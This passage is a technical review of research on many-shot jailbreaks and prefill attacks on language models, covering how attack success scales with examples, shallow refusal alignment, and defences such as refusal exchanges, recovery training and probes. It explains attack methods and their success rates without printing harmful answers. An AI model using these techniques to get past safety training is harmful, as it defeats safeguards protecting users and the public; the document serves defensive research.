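An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the harmful answer is a single word, with $K$ = 0, $C$ = 10 and α = 0.5. With 256 examples, the NLL is 10/√256 = 0.625, and the probability of the answer is $e^{-0.625}$, or about 0.54. The number of examples needed to reach any given NLL is:

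$$n=\left(\frac{C}{\text{NLL}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If a developer doubles $C$ to 20, the attacker needs 1,024 examples to reach the same probability, four times as many as before. If the developer leaves $C$ at 10 and halves α to 0.25, the attacker needs 65,536. With α at zero, extra examples would have no effect. Raising $K$ to 0.7 would cap the probability at about 0.50, however long the prompt.

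The law predicts the probability of a particular text, which for long answers is very different from the attack's success rate. A model can word a harmful answer in so many ways that any exact wording is extremely unlikely. On the prohibited requests, the NLL was still in the hundreds with 64 examples, although the attack succeeded up to 37% of the time.

The NLL can also fall without the attack succeeding. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the NLL fell steadily on Llama-3.1-8B as they added examples, while the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. A falling NLL is therefore a warning sign, but researchers still have to read the model's own answers to know whether the attack works.

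### Why more training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues measured the NLL at several points during ordinary alignment training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training raised the starting level, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few or no examples, but it did not lower α. Additional examples still helped the attacker by the same proportion as before, so a longer prompt could offset the training.

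They then trained on the attack itself. The supervised data contained prompts with up to ten examples, some harmful and some harmless, always followed by a harmless final answer. The researchers tested the trained model with up to 30 examples. Again $C$ rose and α hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, also with up to ten examples per prompt, gave the same result. Increasing the share of these prompts to as much as half of the training mixture made no noticeable difference.

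In the invented example, this corresponds to going from 256 examples to 1,024. This delay could be enough in practice if the context window holds only 500 examples. Anil and colleagues accept this, but point out that adding another jailbreak to the examples can lower the starting level again. Developers could also shorten the window, but the model would then be less useful for long documents.

The experiments cover only a few training recipes. Anil and colleagues say that a different kind of fine-tuning might do better.

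### Adding refusals or warnings to the prompt

A service can also change the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences against prompts with 205 harmful examples. One, the In-Context Defense, put 20 restricted requests with refusals before the attack and reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%. A longer list of refusals might have helped more, but the defender would need to lengthen it whenever the attacker used more examples.

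The other defence added text before and after the prompt to warn the model that the question might be a trick and tell it that it was free to refuse. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%, and the warnings worked about as well against shorter attacks.

The result is promising, but the researchers did not measure how the warnings affected harmless requests, and a model that reads such a warning before every question might become too suspicious. The paper also has a small inconsistency, attributing the figures to the deception category in one place and to all the categories in another. The second description fits better, since the average success rate over the four categories was 59% at 205 examples, while the rate for deception was 73%.

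### In-context learning or context length?

Anil and colleagues attribute the attack to ordinary in-context learning. They tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions, including general knowledge, logic and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the desired answers followed the same kind of power law as in the attack. If the same mechanism explains both, a developer can't easily remove the weakness without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples.

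The matching curves are only suggestive, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. To show that the explanation is possible, the researchers analysed a simple model in which one attention head averages information from all the examples. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the average becomes more stable, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. This is a power law whose exponent is always 1, whereas the exponents measured on Claude models varied with model size.

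Kim and colleagues' results do not easily fit this account. They tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, varying the length, subject and harmfulness of the examples. They concluded that context length was the main factor. Harmless examples and meaningless placeholder text (lorem ipsum) could work as well as harmful examples.

In one test, they compared examples of about 1,000, 250 and 60 tokens. The prompts held either 128 examples or as many as would fit:

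| Model | Length of each example | Success with 128 examples | Success with a full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 1,000 tokens | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 250 tokens | 4% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 60 tokens | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | about 1,000 tokens | 88% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | about 250 tokens | 4% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | about 60 tokens | 68% | 80% |

The Qwen results support the conclusion about length, because 128 examples worked only when they filled the context window. The Llama results fit it less well, because the attack succeeded far more often with 128 of the shortest examples (about 8,000 tokens in total) than with 128 medium-length ones, which took up four times as many tokens.

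The comparison of harmful and harmless examples is also less clear than the conclusion suggests. These are the success rates on Llama-3.1-70B, with examples of about 250 tokens:

| Examples in the prompt | Harmful examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 47% | 83% |
| 8 | 4% | 90% |
| 128 | 4% | 1% |
| 512 (full window) | 85% | 33% |

Harmless examples worked much better than harmful ones in short prompts, but much worse when the context window was full. A single harmless example produced the jump from 3% to 83%, so context length can't explain it.

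A likelier cause is the instruction that Kim and colleagues put at the start of all these prompts, which tells the model to play a role without its usual restrictions. With no examples, the instruction succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen2.5-14B and on 2% to 10% of requests to the other five main models. A single exchange in which an assistant gives a helpful answer may make the model more willing to follow the instruction. If so, the result has more to do with competing objectives than with long contexts.

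The researchers also tried a neutral instruction, but only with harmful examples. The success rate stayed at or below 10% on every model until the context window was full. With 512 examples, it rose to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B, 78% on Llama-3.1-70B and 22% on Qwen2.5-14B. It was 4% on the largest Qwen model and zero on two smaller Llama models. Some models evidently became unreliable near the limit of their context window. But the researchers didn't test harmless examples with the neutral instruction, so we can't tell whether length alone was responsible.

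Kim and colleagues also used only 50 test requests, so each is worth two percentage points. They repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order, but always with the same requests. For a success rate near 50%, the choice of requests alone gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The difference between 47% and 83% is probably real, but many of the smaller differences between subjects may be due to chance.

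Other results suggest that length is not the only cause. On Claude 2.0, prompts full of examples about discrimination did not work for requests about deception, though varied prompts with as many examples did. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kim and colleagues found that a harmless example worked best when they included it twice, with a success rate of 29%. The rate fell to 3% when they repeated the example until it filled the context window.

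Training may explain part of the disagreement. Meta had reported that supervised fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot attacks. When Kim and colleagues tested the eight-billion-parameter version before instruction tuning, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict. After tuning, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. It may have learned to recognise the usual form of the attack without becoming more resistant to attacks in long contexts generally.

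Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage in mixing the subjects of their harmful examples. They also took these examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had generated new ones. Models may have resisted the public examples better if developers had already trained on them, though neither study tested this.

### Do examples act like fine-tuning?

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of each example inside the model. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request and gave these prompts to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded the model's internal representation, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each prompt and reduced it to two dimensions.

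The map was fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, which formed separate groups, so that a request's position on it would have a meaning. With one example in the context, the request lay among the harmful prompts. Each increase in the number of examples moved it closer to the harmless ones, and with 16 it was among them. The model seemed to represent the same request as less harmful as examples were added.

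Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as implicit fine-tuning. In actual fine-tuning, a developer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on an example, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error, which is called a gradient step. Earlier research had shown that simplified versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models, can produce the effect of gradient steps while reading examples, without changing their stored weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that harmful examples in a prompt act like temporary training on harmful data.

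Their calculation gives the resulting change in the representation $Z$ of a request $x$:

$$\Delta Z(x)\approx-\eta\,J(x)\,\frac{g_1+\dots+g_N}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of examples, and η is the step size. Each $g_i$ measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on one example, and $J(x)$ measures how it would affect the representation of the request. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it treats the effect of a small step as linear.

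The formula assumes, but does not prove, that the examples act like a small gradient step, and shows how the representation would then move. The approximation becomes less reliable as the step grows, and a shift from the harmful group to the harmless one may not be small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation leaves out some details of real models.

The formula also doesn't explain by itself why more examples make the attack stronger. It divides the total by $N$, so a hundred examples that all push in the same direction would move the representation no further than one. The formula would predict the observed drift only if the step size η grew with the number of examples or the later examples pushed harder.

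The drift experiment used only harmful examples, so its result is consistent with implicit fine-tuning but also with other explanations, such as the length of the prompt. Comparing the drift with the effect of harmless examples or dummy text of equal length would help separate learning from length. A more direct test of implicit fine-tuning would be to fine-tune the model on the same examples and check whether its representations move in the same direction.

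### Training on longer attacks

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried fine-tuning again and got a better result than the 2024 study. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained many-shot attacks followed by an appropriate answer, and others contained ordinary conversations and number puzzles to preserve the model's usual abilities.

They combined this with input sanitization, in which the service removes the official user and assistant labels from whatever the user sends. An attacker then has to invent other labels, so half of the attacks in the training data used invented ones. In the tests, two language models judged whether the answers to the longest attacks were appropriate. Where the judges differed, the table gives both figures:

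| Test set | No defence | Labels removed | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted requests, same source as training | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Restricted requests, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Restricted requests, third source | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults, same source as training | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Removing the labels was enough in three of the four tests, but it may not work as well on larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model had trouble following the invented labels, and unusual labels had made the attack slightly stronger on Claude 2.0.

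Fine-tuning also flattened the relationship between NLL and the number of examples, which the earlier training had not done. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the invented labels in their training data, but the number of examples used in training and testing may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48. Their model was therefore never tested on an attack much longer than those in its training data.

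On restricted requests from the same source as the training data, the slope became shallower but not flat. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack might start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They could not test this because it was four times the longest context they used.

Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary use. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and did just as well on a puzzle that it could solve only by learning from examples. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard test of conversation, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference that chance could easily explain. But when the judges compared pairs of answers from ordinary conversations, they preferred the original model 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model, whose answers explained less, about 20% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery think that more varied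 conversations in the training data would solve this.

### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues developed a defence called SafeEnd from their theory of implicit fine-tuning. SafeEnd adds one fixed exchange after the user's prompt, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a company can also use it with another company's model through an API.

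SafeEnd reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o, and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The In-Context Defense, with ten refusals at the start, left the rate on Llama at 55.0%. The paper is inconsistent about the number of examples in the attacks. Its main results give 32 throughout, but a later passage attributes the same undefended rates to 64 examples for Llama and 256 for Qwen.

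The position of the refusal made a large difference. On Llama, the attack success rate was 58.0% with SafeEnd's exchange at the beginning of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Chen and colleagues argue that the exchange works at the end because it corrects the representation of the harmful request. But these models process text from left to right, so text after the request can't change the representation already computed for it and can only affect later computation. A simpler explanation is that the model has just read a refusal when it begins its answer, and continues in the same way.

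SafeEnd, which puts a refusal at the end of every prompt, made the models only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. On one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On a second set, Llama's rose from 8.0% to 8.4% and Qwen's from 1.6% to 3.2%. A competing defence that retrains the model raised Llama's refusals to 28.0% on the first set and 17.0% on the second. SafeEnd lowered scores on tests of reasoning, conversation and long documents by less than one point, and added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 examples.

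An automatic classifier judged whether the attacks succeeded, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. Someone who knew that the service adds a refusal could write a prompt that tells the model to ignore it or treat it as part of a story. Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive attackers. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave out the exchange containing the refusal, whereas they would have to retrain the model to remove a defence added by fine-tuning.

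### Is there always a prompt that works?

Wolf, Wies and colleagues asked in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) whether any amount of alignment could make a model safe against every prompt. According to Anil and colleagues' summary of the paper's theorem, if a model performs Bayesian inference over its context, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any behaviour it is capable of.

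Bayesian inference means revising the probabilities of different explanations as evidence arrives. Here the model would be working out what sort of assistant the text describes. In the simplest case there are two possibilities, one that refuses restricted requests and one that complies. If each example is $r$ times as likely to come from the compliant assistant, then after $n$ independent examples:

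$$\text{odds of the compliant assistant}=\text{initial odds}\times r^n$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the initial odds are one to a million and $r$ is 3. After 13 examples the odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the compliant assistant. If safety training lowers the initial odds by a factor of a thousand, the attacker needs 19 examples instead of 13. As with a change to $C$ in the power law, the training raises the number of examples needed but does not prevent the attack.

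The conclusion holds only if the model already gives the behaviour some probability, however small, so the argument doesn't apply to abilities that the model lacks. The examples must also favour the compliant assistant. If a model learned to treat a long series of harmful answers as a sign of an attack, adding more would not help the attacker.

The assumption of Bayesian inference is uncertain. In the two-assistant calculation, once the compliant assistant is the likely one, each further example cuts the remaining doubt to about a third. The measured power laws fall much more slowly, so real models clearly don't follow the two-assistant calculation. This doesn't refute the theorem, because a calculation with many possible assistants could behave differently.

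The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists. The prompt may be too long for the context window, and the attacker may have no practical way to find it. A service can make the search harder by changing the model's input after the attacker submits it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, SafeEnd kept the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B at or below about 4% as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256.

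## Prefilled answers and refusals that last a few tokens

Many-shot prompts and the SafeEnd defence both add text before the model's answer. With a prefill, someone also writes the beginning of the answer, and the model continues from there.

Developers have ordinary reasons to prefill a model's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5, recommends prefills for controlling the format of an answer, skipping introductory remarks and keeping Claude in character during role play. For example, if a program needs data in JSON, a format that usually starts with a curly bracket, the developer can write the bracket and the model will normally go straight on to the data.

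A prefill also skips the opening words of the answer, where most refusals occur, so the model will refuse only if training has taught it to refuse partway through an answer too.

### Giving a base model a refusal to continue

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and aligned versions of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They used 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test set. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

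The aligned models refused in very uniform words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then prefilled the base models' answers with openings of this kind. These are the shares of harmful answers:

| Prefilled opening | Llama base model | Gemma base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
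| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without prefill, the rates for the aligned versions were 0% and 2.1%, so a few prefilled words made the base models almost as safe as the aligned ones on this test. The base models had learned from pretraining text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they have just declined.

Safety fine-tuning could therefore do very well on direct requests by changing little more than the first few words of a response. Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token to see whether this had happened.

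### Comparing the models token by token

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of next-token probabilities, $P$, differs from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $P$ comes from the aligned model and $Q$ from the base model. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions differ more.

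In an invented case with only two options, a refusing word and any other word, the aligned model gives the refusing word a probability of 0.99 at the first position and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.90), or about 2.2. If the probabilities at the thirtieth position are 0.12 and 0.10, the divergence is only about 0.002. The aligned model would then be hardly more likely than the base model to start refusing at that position.

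Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They gave both versions of each model the instruction and the first part of the harmful answer, then measured how much the two versions' predictions for the next token diverged. In both model families, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens of the answer than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

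The divergence may also decline because a longer text leaves less doubt about what comes next, so any two competent models may agree more as it goes on. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar decline in settings unrelated to safety. The divergence alone therefore can't prove that refusals in particular are shallow. To show that, researchers have to start the model on a harmful answer and see what it does.

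### How much of the answer must an attacker write?

Qi and colleagues next prefilled the aligned models with the first tokens of the same harmful answers. The attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the prefill grew. On the aligned Llama model, it was 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as the theory of shallow alignment predicts. But even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of the attempts failed. Some of these answers may have been harmful without earning the top rating, and the base model produced top-rated harmful answers to only 68.6% of the instructions. The aligned model may also have kept some ability to refuse later in an answer. "Shallow" means that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, though later tokens may still be affected.

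### Sampling and fine-tuning

An attacker can also get a compliant opening without prefilling it. The attacker can tell the model how to begin, as in the 2023 tests of prefix injection, or run an automatic search for a string of text that makes such an opening likely when added to the request.

A third way is to ask repeatedly with different sampling settings, such as temperature, until an answer begins with something other than a refusal. If the model's alignment is shallow, little then stops it from completing the harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues tried many settings on the aligned Llama model and kept the most harmful answer to each HEx-PHI instruction, the attack succeeded on 54.9% of the instructions.

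Shallow alignment may also explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful questions and answers. The share of harmful answers to direct requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of the training answers produced the largest errors and gradients, and the model's predictions changed most at those positions.

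Training on harmless data also weakened refusals. The attack success rate was 13.6% after ten steps on database queries and 22.1% after ten steps on summaries of conversations. After more than 600 steps, it had risen only to 14.9% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the aligned model gave very high probability to friendly openings, which the new data lacked. Training then made large changes to its predictions for the first tokens, which may also have disrupted its refusals.

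To test this, they limited how far fine-tuning could change each token's probability. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of the training answer affects the weights in the same way. Their method multiplies the gradient for token $t$ by:

$$w_t=2\,\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\theta}(y_t)$$

$\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes a token more probable than it was under the original model, at a rate set by the constant $\beta_t$. If training has made a token 55 times as probable, the multiplier is about 0.0007 for $\beta_t$ = 2, so that token has almost no further effect. For $\beta_t$ = 0.1, the multiplier is still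 0.80.

Qi and colleagues used values of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 0.1 at every position the share was 86.2%, so the limit on the first five tokens provided nearly all the protection. A value of 2 at every position reduced the share to 0.5%, but the model learned less from harmless data. The loss was small for database queries and larger for summaries of conversations. On mathematics problems, the model's score fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before fine-tuning. With the limit concentrated on the first five tokens, the score was 37.4%.

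This is stronger evidence than the pattern of gradients, because the researchers changed the treatment of the first tokens and got a different result. The method also needed a slow start to training. Without it, the rate was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. The method could protect a service that fine-tunes models for its customers, but attackers who do their own training have no reason to use it.

### Training a model to turn back

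A direct fix is to teach the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the aligned Llama model to refuse immediately. The other half, they started its response with the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal.

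Ordinary safety training raises $P(r \mid x)$, the probability of a refusal $r$ to a request $x$. The new examples also raise $P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$, the probability of a refusal after the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, $h_{\le k}$. The text of these examples breaks off mid-sentence and makes little sense, so human writers would be unlikely to produce it. The researchers also trained the model on its own earlier answers to harmless requests, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

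| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Searched-for string, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Searched-for string, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

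The training stopped nearly all prefill attacks from succeeding and made the other two attacks less effective. It also raised the divergence from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers. The low divergence before this training was therefore not an inevitable result of long texts, which makes the original measurement more convincing.

The model became only slightly worse at ordinary tasks. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The test doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Qi and colleagues had to add their examples to a finished model because Meta had not released Llama 2's alignment data. They expect that including the examples from the start would work better.

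The prefills in these tests were at most 40 tokens long, while the training examples included up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the model had learned to switch to a refusal at any point in a harmful answer or only within the 100 tokens covered in training.

### Prefills of hundreds or thousands of tokens

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prefills. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens, used the first part of each answer as a prefill, and checked whether the next 50 tokens contained a refusal.

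Most models without special training almost stopped refusing when a few dozen tokens of their answer were prefilled. On one test set, a 25-token prefill cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, but still refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemma and Llama models that had received Qi and colleagues' recovery training. These models refused more often than ordinary ones, but less often as the prefill grew longer. After 500 tokens, they refused about 40% of the time on average. The Gemma model refused 47% to 61% of the time on four test sets, compared with 0% to 1.3% without the training. The training clearly helped with prefills five times as long as its longest examples, but it didn't make the models refuse reliably.

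#### Reusing the start of an answer

Zhang and colleagues found a way to recover refusals without retraining. Chat software normally inserts a few marker tokens, called the assistant header, between the user's message and the model's answer. When they inserted this header again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often refused.

One would expect this from shallow alignment. The header marks the start of an answer, and safety training has taught the model to refuse at that point. A service can pause every hundred tokens or so, add the header to a copy of the answer and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the service stops the answer. After 500 harmful tokens, this check produced refusals 79% to 94% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and over 95% on Claude Sonnet 4.

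A second version of the defence doesn't require the model to write anything. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal state, a list of numbers, at the inserted header. They trained a probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate harmful from harmless conversations. The training conversations included only the first 500 tokens of each answer, yet the probe detected nearly 100% of the harmful prefills at every length up to 2,500 tokens. Probes that used the state at the last token of the answer, without a new header, were less accurate.

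The results suggest that the models retained information about harm even when they did not act on it. But the roughly 40% for recovery training measures how often a model stops by itself, while the nearly 100% for the probe measures how often a detector notices several hundred tokens of openly harmful text. A separate safety classifier, IBM's Granite Guardian, also caught 96% to almost 100% of the 500-token prefills on Gemma.

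The probe's clearest advantage is speed. It reuses calculations the language model has already made, so it takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is. A separate classifier has to process the whole text again, which took nearly 500 milliseconds for 10,000 tokens.

#### Over-refusal and later fine-tuning

The probe rarely flagged harmless conversations as harmful. On Gemma, it flagged 0.4% of conversations in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, and at most 1.8% in seven ordinary test sets. These figures leave out the model's own refusals, which made up 14.0% of its responses on XSTest. Recovery training did not raise that rate on Gemma, where it was 12.8% afterwards, but Zhang and colleagues report that the training caused more over-refusal on Llama 2.

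Fine-tuning on harmless instructions easily undid the recovery training. After 50 steps, Gemma's refusals at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still detected over 99% after 1,000 steps. Qi and colleagues found their repaired model fairly resistant, with no more than 4% harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning, but they tested it on direct requests. Refusals in the middle of an answer may be easier to lose than refusals at the start.

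### Showing the model how to turn back

In-context learning can teach the same behaviour without changing the weights. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, put example conversations before a restricted request and then prefilled the answer with six compliant tokens. In some examples the assistant refused immediately. In others it began to agree and then turned back with the word "however". These are the success rates for four of the nine models on a test set called AdvBench, according to a judge model:

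| Model | No examples | Immediate refusals | Examples that turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% |

Examples of immediate refusals often failed to stop prefilled answers, probably because they only show the model how to begin a response, and the attacker has already written the beginning. An example that starts to comply and then refuses also shows the model how to continue from that beginning.

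The defence helped less on SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider range of subjects. There, the examples that turn back reduced the attack success rate only from 68.2% to 62.9% on Vicuna-7B and from 42.0% to 37.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Combining the prefill with another known jailbreak also weakened the defence, raising the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 10% to between 72% and 78% on a third test set.

The examples also caused serious over-refusal in most of the models, and larger models were no better. Xue and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of sentences with this structure in pretraining data, but did not test that explanation. A simpler possibility is that a model shown only refusals learns to refuse whatever comes next.

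The measured success rate here also depended on how success was judged. With no defence, the rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 22.9% according to the judge model but 73.1% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The model often stopped after finishing the attacker's sentence, without giving any useful information. Zhang and colleagues also looked for refusal phrases, so some of the answers they counted as failures to refuse may have been equally uninformative.

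### Claude stops accepting prefills

A company that runs its own model can take the simpler step of not accepting prefills. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't support them, according to the 5 February 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, and later models have the same restriction. In the forum post *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn quotes the error for a request to Claude Opus 4.7, which requires the conversation to end with a user message.

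The release notes give no reason for the change. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic calls prefills of incomplete answers "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". This remark comes right after the announcement of the change, so safety was probably a motive, although Anthropic doesn't say so directly.

The restriction on prefills covers only the answer Claude is about to write. An API user can still invent complete earlier turns in which Claude seems to have cooperated with misuse, as in many-shot jailbreaking. According to the system card, Opus 4.6 is less vulnerable to this than other models, but still vulnerable. Anthropic also kept prefills available in its internal safety audits, where an automated auditor uses them to learn more about the model.

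Honest developers lose prefills as a convenient tool. For one of the main uses, they can switch to structured outputs, a feature that makes Claude's answers follow a format set by the developer. It left its test phase a week before the release of Opus 4.6. It doesn't replace some other uses of prefills, such as keeping a character's voice in a story.

### Models on other people's computers

Anthropic can enforce this rule because customers' requests pass through its software before reaching the model. The customer sends a list of labelled messages. The software checks that the last one comes from the user, joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens and adds the header that starts Claude's answer.

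Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can prefill its answers. The developer can distribute software that rejects prefills, but the user can edit or replace it, and the weights don't record who wrote each token. For similar reasons, Zhang and colleagues recommend their method mainly for services whose operator controls the software.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) measures how well recent models resist prefills without such outside protection. The study, from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers 23 kinds of prefill and 50 models from six providers. Its main test set has 179 clearly harmful requests, many of them about weapons of mass destruction. An answer counted as harmful only if two separate judge models agreed.

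Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates often above 95%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family they were less safe. Some large models that reason before answering resisted general-purpose prefills better, but not reliably.

The highest rates count a request as answered if any of 115 prefills worked, so they apply to a persistent attacker. Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. One large model answered 83% of these requests at least once, so prefills were not its only weakness. Most of the other large models usually refused the plain requests, and prefills made a much bigger difference for them.

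The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely mainly on safeguards trained into the weights, and an attacker who has the weights can train the model too. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their repaired Llama model on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 55.2% of direct requests, compared with 88.9% for the unrepaired model.

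## Why refusal training changes mostly the first tokens

Developers usually train a model on whole refusals. Qi and colleagues quote one from Llama 2 that is 325 tokens long, yet the aligned models they examined differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to "autoregressive consistency", the tendency of a language model to give high probability to tokens that continue in the direction a text has already taken.

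Their formal definition is strict. A base model is autoregressively consistent on a set of answers if, for any small number ε, each answer has a position $t_c$ after which:

$$p(y_{t+1}\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_t)>1-\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Beyond that position, the model predicts every next token with near certainty. Program code sometimes comes close to this, because its syntax leaves few choices. Lyu and colleagues assume that this near certainty also holds for refusals and harmful answers.

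### The gradient argument

A model calculates a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss at each position is the negative log-likelihood of the correct token. If $p$ is that token's probability and $z$ its logit, the gradient of the loss is:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=p-1$$

Suppose a base model assigns the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05. The gradient on that word's logit is −0.95, so training raises the logit strongly. Ten tokens into the refusal, the model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.98, and the gradient is only −0.02, about 48 times smaller.

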